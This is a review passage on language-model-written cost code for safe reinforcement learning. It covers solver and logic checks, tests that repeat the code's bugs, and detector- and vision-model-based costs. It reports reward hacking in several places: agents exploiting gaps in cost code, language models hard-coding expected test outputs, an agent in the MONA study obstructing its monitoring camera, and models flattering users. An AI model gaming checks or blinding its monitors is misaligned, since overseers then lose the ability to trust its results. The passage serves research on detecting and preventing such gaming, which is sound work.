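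Their framework first looks up a similar solved problem, which the model uses as an example when proposing a function. A quick test on 5,000 sampled points discards bad proposals, and SMT solvers check the rest. If a check fails, the model receives the violated conditions and any counterexamples. It gets up to five main attempts, each with up to four refinements. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 of the 100 systems this way, compared with 41 from a single prompt. GPT-4o improved from 17 to 46. The ten systems Claude failed to solve had complicated dynamics, such as combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms. Sometimes the model found no valid function, and sometimes the solvers ran out of time.

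The results show that a solver's feedback can make a model's mathematics much more reliable. Each problem supplied the unsafe region as a formula, so none tested whether a model can translate a rule into one. The method also needs equations of motion, which a designer may not have for a robot that pushes boxes.

### Checking formulas in temporal logic

Rules about the order of events need a different kind of check. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as G for "always" and F for "eventually" to ordinary logic, so "never get too close" becomes G(¬too_close). *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, which translates driving instructions into LTL and checks the resulting formulas against safety formulas that people supply.

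The system converts the instruction's formula and each safety formula into automata, machines that accept or reject sequences of events. It then checks whether each safety automaton accepts every sequence that the instruction's automaton accepts. If one doesn't, the system extracts a sequence that breaks that safety formula. GPT-4 explains what went wrong, and a smaller model fine-tuned for the task rewrites the formula.

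On 300 navigation tasks, 98 to 100 per cent of the first translations conflicted with the safety formulas, depending on the model. None of the final translations did, because the system outputs only formulas that pass its checks. On a larger set of tasks, consistency with the original instruction fell from 94.7 to 91.1 per cent as fine-tuning put more weight on safety.

One of the printed examples loses part of its instruction. The driver asks to go straight for 200 metres first. The repaired formula requires the car, once at the start, to satisfy

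F(str_200m) ∨ G(¬str_200m)

This means the car either goes straight for 200 metres at some point or never does. Every journey satisfies the formula, so it no longer requires the 200 metres. It still passed the safety check, which tests only whether a formula permits something unsafe. Designers who use LTL for cost code should also use a solver to check whether any clause is always true, because a prohibition that is always satisfied has a cost of 0 everywhere.

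### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

A model that writes tests for its own cost code can repeat the same mistake in both. If the code wrongly measures "0.3 metres from hazards" from the centre, the tests will probably do the same, and the code will pass.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured a related effect with five models on three sets of Python problems. They collected faulty programs the models had written, keeping only those that failed at most half of the reference tests. A model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a fresh one that contained only the task description. A test counted as finding the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed. Models found about 14 per cent of the faults when they wrote tests in the same conversation and 25 per cent when they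 wrote them in a fresh one.

Seeing the code seems to make the models miss faults. Given both the description and the code, they did only about 2 percentage points better than with the code alone, so they were apparently relying on the code to decide what was correct. Asking them to reason step by step or to verify their own tests didn't close the gap. With self-verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests but still found fewer faults than with the description alone. Coverage was above 95 per cent in most settings, so high coverage is little evidence that tests can find faults.

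*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) also found that faulty code in a prompt leads models to write tests that the code passes. Models' own code seemed to mislead them less than other code did, so the source of the code may matter less than its presence in the prompt.

The simplest precaution is to generate the tests in a new conversation, from the rule and the sensor description, before any cost code exists. Using a different model is better, given Nogueira and colleagues' results. Neither precaution is enough, since even the tests written from the description alone missed three-quarters of the faults, although the faults were deliberately hard to detect.

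Cases labelled by people add information that the model doesn't have. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used such labels to repair safety rules for software agents and household robots. People marked 291 recorded runs as safe or unsafe, without having to identify the step that caused the problem. The system collects the runs that the current rules misjudge, finds which conditions best separate the missed violations from the false alarms, and uses those conditions to edit the rules. For example, it might exempt temporary files from a rule against deleting files. After four or five rounds, the rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for software agents and 0.93 for robots (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The rules remained readable, but the system could build them only from a fixed list of 16 to 24 conditions per domain, so it would have missed any danger that none of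 those conditions described.

The owner can also settle ambiguous wording before anyone writes tests. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall (2026) had a model translate safety requirements for dialysis machines into logic several times and used a solver to check whether the translations were equivalent. Differences between translations suggest that a requirement has more than one plausible reading. Concrete counterexamples also helped the model make repairs, raising verified accuracy on a set of questions about the machines from 55.4 to 98.5 per cent.

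One translation of the robot's rule might measure distance from the centre of a hazard, and another from its edge. If the hazard has a radius of 0.2 metres, a robot 0.4 metres from its centre is only 0.2 metres from its edge, so the translations give different results. Someone can show the owner a picture of the robot in that position, ask whether it is too close, and add the answer to the test set, so the owner doesn't need to read either formula.

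## How a constrained learner exploits gaps in cost code

Cost code that passes careful tests can still miss some violations. A *gap* is a set of states that break the rule but receive no cost, such as every collision with a pillar when the code doesn't check for pillars. In most software, a bug appears as often as the inputs that trigger it. But a reinforcement learner influences which states it visits, so it can visit a gap increasingly often if that brings more reward. This requires no information about the code, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well.

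### Three routes to the goal

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by three routes. The first crosses a hazard that the cost code flags, the second crosses a hazard that the code misses, and the third is a safe detour. The cost budget is 0, and the robot's score is its reward minus λ times the coded cost.

| Route | Reward | Coded cost | True cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 100 |
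|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hazard | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | −90 |
| Missed hazard | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without the constraint, λ is 0 and the robot crosses the flagged hazard. Adding the constraint makes λ rise, because each crossing adds to the measured cost. Once λ exceeds 1, crossing the missed hazard scores higher than crossing the flagged one, so the robot switches. The measured cost is then 0 and λ stops rising. A larger λ would not move the robot to the detour, because the detour and the route through the missed hazard both have a coded cost of 0, and the route through the missed hazard always scores 3 higher.

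If the code were correct, both hazard routes would incur a penalty of λ, and the robot would switch to the detour once λ exceeded 4. With the gap, the constraint reduces the reward from 10 to 9 and prevents no violations. The logged cost still falls from 1 to 0, so training appears to have succeeded.

In the two-action example from *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, the true costs kept raising the penalty weight λ, which served as a warning. When the same faulty code supplies both the penalty and the measured cost, λ settles just above 1, so there is no such warning.

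### Rare before training, common afterwards

Suppose an untrained robot crosses the hazard that the code flags in 50 episodes out of 100, crosses the one it misses in 1 and takes the detour in 49. The code misses 1 violation in 51, or about 2 per cent. Training removes the violations that the code can detect but not the others. The trained robot crosses the missed hazard in all 100 episodes, so the code now misses every violation.

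The trained robot may still spend very little of its time in the gap. If crossing the gap takes three steps of each 1,000-step episode, only 0.3 per cent of the robot's states are in it. Every episode then includes a violation, but a random sample of 100 states from these episodes has a 74 per cent chance of containing none from the gap.

Wrong thresholds are especially easy to exploit. Suppose the code penalises the robot for coming within 0.27 metres of a hazard, but the correct limit is 0.3. With eight hazards on a floor of 10 by 10 metres, the unpenalised rings between the two limits cover about 0.4 per cent of the floor. But training tends to put the robot in these rings, because the shortest path around a hazard follows the edge of the penalised zone.

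The robot can also create the conditions for an error. The Push2 function with the shifted list ignores hazards in one of 16 directions. For a robot with a random heading, a nearby hazard lies in that direction about 6 per cent of the time. If the ignored direction is straight ahead, a trained robot can drive up to the centre of a hazard and back out at no cost.

### The theory of reward gaming

Researchers first studied this problem in reward functions, where they call it *reward hacking*, reward gaming or specification gaming. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average totals that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

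J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A change of policy can look better under one function and be worse under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable when the learner may choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random. The only exceptions are pairs of functions that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function ranks all policies as equal.

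The definition fits the three routes if you compare their complete scores. At λ = 5, the route through the missed hazard scores 9 under the coded cost and the detour scores 6. Under the true cost, they score 4 and 6, so their order reverses.

Comparing only the coded and true costs would understate the problem. If the robot must always use the same route, the two costs never rank a pair of routes in opposite orders. The coded cost treats the route through the missed hazard and the detour as equal, which the definition allows. A constrained learner then chooses between them by reward, so it takes the route through the hazard, which earns more reward.

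Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to pure reward optimisation. It can help, but a cost function with gaps is itself an imperfect proxy. They also caution that hacking is far from guaranteed even when a pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their standard too restrictive and argues that a definition needs a threshold for the true reward. It counts a proxy as hackable if fully optimising that proxy yields a lower true reward than some reference policy does.

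### Experiments on flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine deliberately flawed reward functions in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents scored lower on the true reward, and in four of those five the decline was abrupt. One traffic task was meant to shorten journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small neural networks merged the car they controlled onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped it before the junction, which kept the other traffic moving fast and left the car's passengers stuck.

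The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even when hacking occurred, and the correlation was higher early in training than for the trained agents. Similarly, a cost function could agree well with violation labels on an untrained robot's episodes but much less well on episodes from later in training.

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on model-written cost code with a known gap and counted how often they exploited it. The closest recent evidence about model-written code concerns rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward code for an agent that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles collecting these rewards, and reached the goal in about 5 per cent of episodes.

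In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) used a cost to stop an agent from exploiting a flawed reward. A robot had to carry four units of dirt to a bin, but its reward came from a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt. The robot trained on this reward covered two units with rugs and delivered none. Osei then added a cost of 1 for covering dirt and another for still carrying dirt at the end of an episode, with a fixed λ of 2 and no budget. The robot trained with this cost covered no dirt and delivered two units.

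Besides having the added cost, the new robot trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and true performance fell back towards that of the original robot even though the cost was still in place. The experiment used a single layout with only two ways to cheat, and the cost covered both. A rule for a real living room is unlikely to cover every way to cheat.

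### Exploitation or failure to learn

Osei describes the final policy as free of both exploits, but its reported cost was 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the episode carrying dirt. This was probably a failure to learn rather than an exploit, because an exploit has to raise the score used in training. Picking up a unit without delivering it added 1 through the sensor and subtracted 2 through the penalty, so the robot would have scored more by leaving the unit alone.

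For cost code, comparing the coded cost with trusted violation labels narrows down the cause:

| Coded cost | True violations | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| High | Many | The robot hasn't learned to obey, or λ is still too low |
| Low | Many | The code has a gap |
| High | Few | False alarms or a safety margin |
| Low | Few | The robot obeys, or makes little progress |

When the cost code misses a hazard, a robot can violate the constraint without exploiting the gap. For example, a clumsy robot might stumble into the hazard in 2 per cent of episodes throughout training. If the robot is exploiting the gap, violations that the code misses should become more common as the coded cost falls, and episodes with these violations should earn more reward than safe ones.

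Automatic detectors can mistake slow progress for reward hacking. Wang, Tang and colleagues' detector warned of reward hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 per cent, but an agent that is improving slowly can also meet these conditions. On one task, the success rate rose from 71 to 100 per cent when they switched the detector off, apparently because false warnings had led the language model to rewrite good reward code. The comparison used only three runs per version, and results on this task varied a lot.

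### When errors stay harmless

The best evidence that training can tolerate errors comes from language models. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions. Another language model, the *verifier*, marked each answer against a list of criteria, and the marks became the reward. Three stronger models then judged the results. Models trained with an inexpensive verifier, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only 1 percentage point below those trained with the best verifier in each setting.

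Verifiers that made similar numbers of errors led to different training results. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 score of 0.76 for agreement with the stronger models and was among the best verifiers for training. Qwen3 8B agreed with them about equally well, but it got worse when it marked its own answers during training. Plesner and colleagues did not investigate which errors caused the difference. Their scores also measure average quality, which would hardly change if a model broke an important rule in 1 per cent of cases.

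*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, offers a likely explanation. It concludes that whether the learner can trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one experiment it describes, a checker wrongly accepted answers with the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it before training.

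Applied to cost code, this suggests three kinds of harmless error:

- **Unrewarding errors.** If the route across the missed hazard earned 5 instead of 9, the robot would prefer the detour.
- **Unreachable errors.** A missed hazard in a locked room has no effect. Nor does one that the robot never happens to try, although longer training or a larger network may change that.
- **Random errors.** If the code missed 30 per cent of violations at random, both hazard routes would have an average cost of 0.7. The detour would still win once λ exceeded 4/0.7, or about 5.7.

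*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how random checker errors affect language-model training. The effect depends on J, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Errors mainly slow learning when J is positive, but the model gets worse when J is negative. Experiments with random errors in programming tasks showed the predicted switch at J = 0. Gupta and Joshi add that random errors can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited.

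Random errors do more harm when there is a budget. Language-model training typically compares each answer with others to the same question, which cancels out a constant rate of wrongly accepted answers. A budget is an absolute number, so these errors do not cancel out. If the code misses 30 per cent of violations, a robot with a budget of 25 violations can commit about 36. False alarms alone can also exceed the budget, as in the earlier example of a learned classifier.

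Cost code is deterministic, so a robot that finds a gap can exploit it repeatedly. The reassuring results on random errors therefore apply better to noisy sensors than to cost code that lacks a test for pillars.

### Defences during training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several defences on language models. In one task, the models wrote programs and could cheat by, for example, hard-coding the outputs that the tests expected. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

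| Defence | Cheating | Problems solved on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on known exploits | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Separate auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The rewards came from learned models, so the figures don't carry over to cost code. But similar defences exist for cost code, and the ranking is a reasonable starting point.

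A held-out judge, such as a person watching videos or a contact sensor that the cost code doesn't use, can count violations independently. This doesn't reduce the robot's reward, and exploitation makes violations more frequent, so fewer episodes are needed to find one. If the trained robot violates the rule in every episode, one episode is enough. If it does so in 10 per cent of episodes, 29 episodes give a 95 per cent chance of seeing a violation. Finding the same gap by labelling random states could take thousands of labels. The judge should assess trained robots, preferably at several checkpoints.

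A judge can also check a random sample of episodes during training. Suppose it checks one episode in ten and adds a cost of 1 if the robot crossed the missed hazard. The route through the hazard then has an average cost of 0.1, and the detour becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 30. The robot may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, though, so the final evaluation needs a different judge. To prepare their auditor for this kind of exploitation, Beigi and colleagues trained it against a second model that searched for exploits and tried to avoid detection.

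If three cost functions score each state and the learner uses the highest cost, a gap remains only where all three miss the violation. A majority vote would be worse, since it would overrule a single correct warning. However, false alarms add up when the learner uses the highest cost. If each version wrongly flags a different 1 per cent of permitted states, together they flag about 30 steps in 1,000, more than a budget of 25 allows. Using the highest cost also can't correct mistakes that all three versions share. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

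A safety margin of 0.15 metres would more than cover the error in a cost function that uses 0.27 metres instead of 0.3. But no margin around hazards helps if the code ignores pillars. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, the loss of reward from asking for a margin was small compared with the improvement in safety.

**Staying close to a trusted policy.** Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. A common way to do both is to subtract β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy departs from a trusted one. For a single choice between routes, the best policy under this penalty gives each route a probability proportional to

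p₀ × exp(score/β)

where p₀ is the route's probability under the trusted policy. Suppose the trusted robot takes the detour 99 per cent of the time and crosses the missed hazard 1 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, training raises the second figure to about 80 per cent. With β = 3, it rises only to 2.7 per cent. However, the larger penalty would equally hold back a safe short cut with a reward of 9. In Beigi and colleagues' tests on flattery, the same kind of penalty reduced the tendency to agree with users' mistakes from 67.6 to 53.8 per cent but lowered helpfulness from 79.2 to 70.1.

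The trusted policy also limits what this defence can achieve. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy under its repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. That guarantee is weak if the reference policy often breaks the rule. Distance from a trusted policy can also be used to detect problematic policies, but not reliably. Pan and colleagues tested three such detectors on five tasks, measuring how often each rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would do so half the time, and each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

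**Adding found exploits to the tests.** Once someone sees the robot cross a missed hazard, they can make that case a permanent test, and the language model can correct the code. The robot may then move to the next gap. Suppose four missed routes have rewards of 9, 8.5, 8 and 7, a fifth has a reward of 5, and the detour has a reward of 6. The designer must close four gaps, retraining after each repair, before the detour becomes the best route. The fifth gap remains but doesn't matter for this task. An automatic memory of unsafe states, like the one Gao and colleagues used to add costs near past violations, would not find these gaps if the cost code decides which states count as unsafe.

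Repairs also depend on someone recognising the exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, consider agents whose plans people can't follow. In one of their simulations, an agent is supposed to deliver one block, but it first obstructs the camera that monitors it and then delivers two. A robot whose cost code returns 0 when a sensor fails could learn a similar trick. Their method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. The agent then gains nothing from obstructing the camera to set up a later step, unless the overseer approves. The method gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, and it can't prevent a one-step exploit.

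## Cost code without privileged simulator state

The test `d < 0.3` requires a value for d. A simulator can supply one because it uses the position of every object to compute the next step. Exact quantities that a real robot's sensors would not provide are called *privileged state*.

A designer can still train a camera-guided robot on exact costs, because the simulator can render an image for the policy and pass the true positions to the cost code. Only training uses the cost, to teach the cost critic and adjust the multiplier λ. The finished policy needs neither of these and turns images into actions without computing d. However, the images must contain enough information for the robot to obey the rule. If the camera points forwards and a hazard is behind the robot, the exact cost penalises the robot for backing into something it cannot see, and it may learn never to reverse.

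Exact costs are not available when the images come from the real world. Recorded data usually contain the robot's sensor measurements but not the locations of hazards. These locations are also unknown at every step when a robot trains in a real living room, and when an owner wants to monitor whether the trained robot obeys the rule at home. In these cases, the cost code has to use the robot's sensor readings, the output of an object detector run on the images, or a vision-language model's answers to questions.

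### Code over the robot's own observations

PROCO, Xue and colleagues' method for learning from recordings, uses cost functions that read only the numbers in the robot's observation. This is easier in Push2 than it would be on a real robot, because the simulated radar has separate readings for hazards, pillars and the box. A real laser scanner measures only the distance to an object, so another program would have to identify the objects first.

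A reading can also differ slightly from the quantity in the rule. This happened in Walker2d, the running task where one function missed two violations. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot earns more reward for walking faster but must not exceed a speed of 2.3415. If it reaches 2.40 during a step and slows to 2.20 by the end, it has broken the rule, but the observation includes only the final, permitted speed.

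Xue and colleagues tested the model's functions on 100 known violations:

| Version | Margin below the limit | Threshold | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 2.224 | 98 |
| Second | 10% | 2.107 | 99 |
| Third | 15% | 1.990 | Not reported |

The second version would catch the robot that slowed to 2.20, which the first would miss. A function that used the rule's exact limit would flag fewer states than the first version, so it could have caught at most 98 violations.

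As in Push2, the feedback contained only a percentage and a request for more caution. Neither the rule nor the observation description mentioned when the speed was measured, so the model couldn't have known why its function failed. A wider margin was a reasonable response. Without feedback, the trained walker had a normalised cost of 2.09 and a reward of 0.18. With up to ten rounds of feedback, the cost fell to 0.58, below the safety limit of 1, and the reward fell to 0.09. Some loss of reward was unavoidable because the margin rules out the fastest permitted speeds. Recording the highest speed within each step would have solved the problem without a margin.

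### Code that calls a detector

If the robot has only a camera, the program can call a trained model that finds objects in images:

```python
def get_cost(image, robot):
    vases = detect(image, "vase")     # list of 3D positions
    d = min((distance(robot, v) for v in vases), default=float("inf"))
    return 1 if d < 0.3 else 0
```

The last line matches the owner's rule. But if the detector misses the only vase in the room, the list is empty, d is infinite and the cost is 0, the same as for a room with no vase.

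Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, describe a detailed system of this kind. It stops a robot when something goes wrong and does not train one, but its programs resemble binary cost code:

1. GPT-4o receives images from two cameras that also measure depth. It names the next step of the task and its constraints, such as keeping a pan level.
2. A segmentation model marks the relevant objects or parts in the images. The system uses the depth data to reduce them to a few points in space, such as several on the surface of the pan.
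3. GPT-4o receives the images with the points numbered and writes a program that calculates with their positions. For the pan, the program might check that the surface tilts by no more than 15 degrees.
4. A tracking model follows the points while the program runs. If the program reports a violation, the robot stops and GPT-4o makes a new plan.

Zhou and colleagues disturbed the robot during its tasks and measured how often it still succeeded. They compared their system with DoReMi, which repeatedly asks a vision-language model whether something has gone wrong. These are some of the success rates in simulation:

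| Task | No monitor | DoReMi | Code-as-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks that the robot often drops | 22% | 77% | 88% |
| Stacking blocks with placement errors of up to 3 cm | 15% | 40% | 63% |
| Sweeping half of the blocks into an area | 0% | 17% | 75% |
| Pouring tea while something tilts the pot | 17% | 0% | 37% |

Code counted blocks and measured angles better than the model did when asked directly. In the tea task, DoReMi's estimates of the pot's tilt were wrong so often that the robot did better with no monitor.

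Success rates are only indirect evidence about cost code, because a robot can finish its task despite missed violations and false alarms. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often the monitor's judgments were correct. They argue that this measure doesn't suit code that runs continuously, and that there is no standard way to score warnings about failures that haven't happened yet.

In a separate test of the segmentation model, the overlap between the areas it marked as object parts and the correct areas averaged about 60 per cent of their combined area. Using one camera instead of two reduced average success in shelving a book from 65 to 40 per cent. Some objects were hidden from view, and GPT-4o sometimes mistook a surface for a line when it wrote the code. Poor perception can therefore cause errors in the program itself as well as in its inputs.

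Other systems give the model less code to write. *LabGuard* (2026) converts laboratory rules into structured records, which a compiler uses to select ready-made checks, such as one for incompatible chemicals. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks conditions against a snapshot of the scene before and after every action, and halts the robot at the first violation. A monitor like this can't detect a violation involving an object missing from the snapshot.

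A text description of the scene can replace a list of objects. Lou and colleagues produce such descriptions with handwritten templates and suggest image-captioning models as an alternative. A caption that omits a vase would have the same effect as a detector that misses it.

Speed matters more for monitoring than for training. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may lead to the collision the monitor should prevent. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre in half a second, so a monitor that takes that long may be too late. During training, the cost code can process the images after the episode has ended.

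### Asking a vision-language model

A program can also leave the whole judgment to a vision-language model:

```python
def get_cost(image):
    answer = ask_model(image, "Is the robot within 0.3 metres of a vase?")
    return 1 if answer == "yes" else 0
```

No published work appears to have tested cost code in this form. DoReMi's results suggest that distances and angles would be hard to estimate accurately, although current models may do better. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that three general-purpose models could predict unsafe events. The best model and input depended on the safety goal. The evaluation was offline, so the predictions did not affect what the robots did.

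An option that needs less compute is CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) shows a CLIP danger score rising several steps before the cost does in one run of a car-racing task. If this happened reliably, image scores could give the early warning that a binary collision cost lacks.

### VLM-Safe-RL

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this idea much more thoroughly in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, adds image scores to a standard Lagrangian learner. It still needs the simulator's collision cost, which it leaves unchanged, so the experiments do not show whether image scores could replace that cost.

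The policy receives numerical observations, while CLIP compares images of the scene with four descriptions of good driving and four of bad driving. One of the bad ones is "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The scores enter training in two places. The good-driving score adds a bonus to the reward:

new reward = reward + 0.1 × κ × good-driving score

The weight κ is between 0 and 1 and normally grows with the absolute difference between the two scores. The update of the multiplier λ uses the bad-driving score averaged over each batch of training episodes.

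The effect on λ was negligible. On the racing task, the bad-driving score averaged 0.624. The method subtracts 0.5 and multiplies the result by 0.01, which adds about 0.001 to the difference between the measured cost and the budget. That difference was typically around 15. Averaging also discards the order of the images, so even a perfect danger score could not have given advance warning once averaged.

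Any benefit therefore had to come almost entirely from the reward bonus. Tetteh and Fleming counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget. They used three levels of the driving simulator MetaDrive and a task from Bullet Safety-Gym in which a car must avoid puddles and a moving box:

| Task | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without image scores | Catastrophes with image scores |
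|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The 95 per cent interval for the reduction on the hard level is 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points, so some improvement is likely. Its size is uncertain, since a repeat with the same settings and five training runs had a catastrophe rate of 27.6 per cent. Some cars may also have avoided collisions by hardly driving. With image scores, 28.6 per cent of episodes on the hard level had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2 per cent without them. On the easy level, all three runs with image scores did worse than those without, and Tetteh and Fleming could not identify the cause. The levels differ in map size as well as traffic, so the results don't show that image scores help in dense traffic.

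The test for advance warning covered only the racing task and used 360 episodes from two trained policies. For each score, it measured the probability that a random frame shortly before a collision scores higher than a random frame with no collision coming, which would be 0.5 for a useless score. Across six definitions of "shortly before", from 1 to 40 steps, all 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores tended to be lower before collisions. This is much stronger evidence than the single run in *Seeing Before Colliding*, although image scores might still give advance warning in MetaDrive.

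The racing task also shows that a low cost can be misleading, because most of the apparent gain in safety over an unconstrained learner came from driving less. None of the trained policies completed even the first of seven stages in 950 test episodes. The unconstrained learner travelled 5.69 units with a cost of 342, while VLM-Safe-RL travelled 2.31 units with a cost of 16. Across six methods, average cost and average distance travelled had a correlation of 0.98. Distance doesn't explain all of the variation in cost, because four of the methods travelled about equally far and their costs still differed by a factor of 2.5.

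A side result from Tetteh and Fleming suggests how a CLIP signal might work as cost code. They tested whether a recalibrated κ could identify collisions already in progress on the racing task. Of 25,000 frames from 25 episodes, 269 showed a collision. Flagging every frame with κ above 0.2 caught 87 per cent of these, but fewer than 13 per cent of the flags were correct. That means more than 1,800 flags, or over 72 per episode, compared with an average of 11 collision frames. The false alarms alone would far exceed a budget of 25.

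The choice of captions may be part of the problem. In a separate sample of 2,400 frames from the racing and MetaDrive tasks, the good-driving captions always matched the frames better than the bad-driving ones did, and Tetteh and Fleming could not separate the effect of the wording from that of the scene. The full title of *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) similarly states that a vision-language safety score "measures its caption bank".

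### Random and systematic misses

A detector's overall miss rate poorly predicts how much its errors harm training. Suppose driving close past a vase earns 3 more in reward than a detour but puts the robot inside the forbidden zone for ten steps. With exact costs, the detour becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 3/10 = 0.30.

A detector that misses 5 per cent of frames at random has little effect. The ten steps have an average cost of 9.5, so the detour is better once λ exceeds 3/9.5, or about 0.32. With a budget of 25 violating steps, the robot can commit 25/0.95, or about 26.

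Now suppose another detector finds every ceramic vase but never a glass one, and glass vases account for 5 per cent of the violations in the test images. Its miss rate is the same, but it misses a whole category of violations, as faulty cost code can. The penalty for driving past a glass vase stays at 0 however high λ rises, so the robot will do it whenever this saves time.

Real detectors' errors are usually partly systematic and partly random. Successive frames look alike, so a detector that misses a vase in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The robot can exploit such errors if its own observations indicate when they will occur. If a detector fails only in low evening sun, for example, a robot with a camera can learn to take the short cut in the evening and the detour at noon. The same failures are effectively random for a robot that navigates by radar and has no information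 about the light.

No published experiment appears to have compared random and systematic detector errors in constrained reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues' tests with a real robot arm suggest that the type of object can affect the success rate. When someone moved the object during grasping, DoReMi succeeded in 67 per cent of trials with transparent objects and 83 per cent with deformable ones, while Code-as-Monitor succeeded in 93 and 97 per cent. There were only 30 trials of each kind, and transparent objects may also be harder to grasp.

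A safety margin can compensate for errors of a few centimetres in the detector's distances, but not for a vase that the detector misses entirely. An ultrasonic sensor can detect glass, so it could find glass vases that the detector misses. For the same reason, it would be a better monitor for the finished robot than the detector used in training.

### What a reader can still check

Readable code is still useful when it depends on an unreadable detector, but it explains less of the decision. If the vase program returns 1 and records the detected position and the distance of 0.25 metres, a person can check both against the image. If the vase is really a lamp, the detector is at fault, while a correct distance of 0.35 metres would suggest a problem with the threshold. When the program returns 0, there may be nothing to check, because the record has no entry for a vase the detector missed.

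A reader can still check the whole distance test, but not whether the detector finds every vase. In the version that asks a vision-language model, the reader can check little beyond the question in the code. The question can reveal a wrong distance or a forgotten object, but the measurement and the comparison with 0.3 metres happen inside the model.

Privileged state can help with testing even if the finished cost code doesn't use it. A designer can place vases of different materials in a simulator, render them from many angles and compare the detector's output with the true positions. The simulator supplies the labels, so separate miss rates for glass and ceramic are easy to measure.

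These rates may not hold for real images. Zhou and colleagues had to retrain their segmentation model on 100 recordings from each simulator because simulated and real images differed so much, so someone still has to label real images of each important kind of object. If the detector finds the glass vase in all of 59 randomly chosen images of it, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses the vase in fewer than 5 per cent of images taken under similar conditions. The designer would need a separate sample for evening light.
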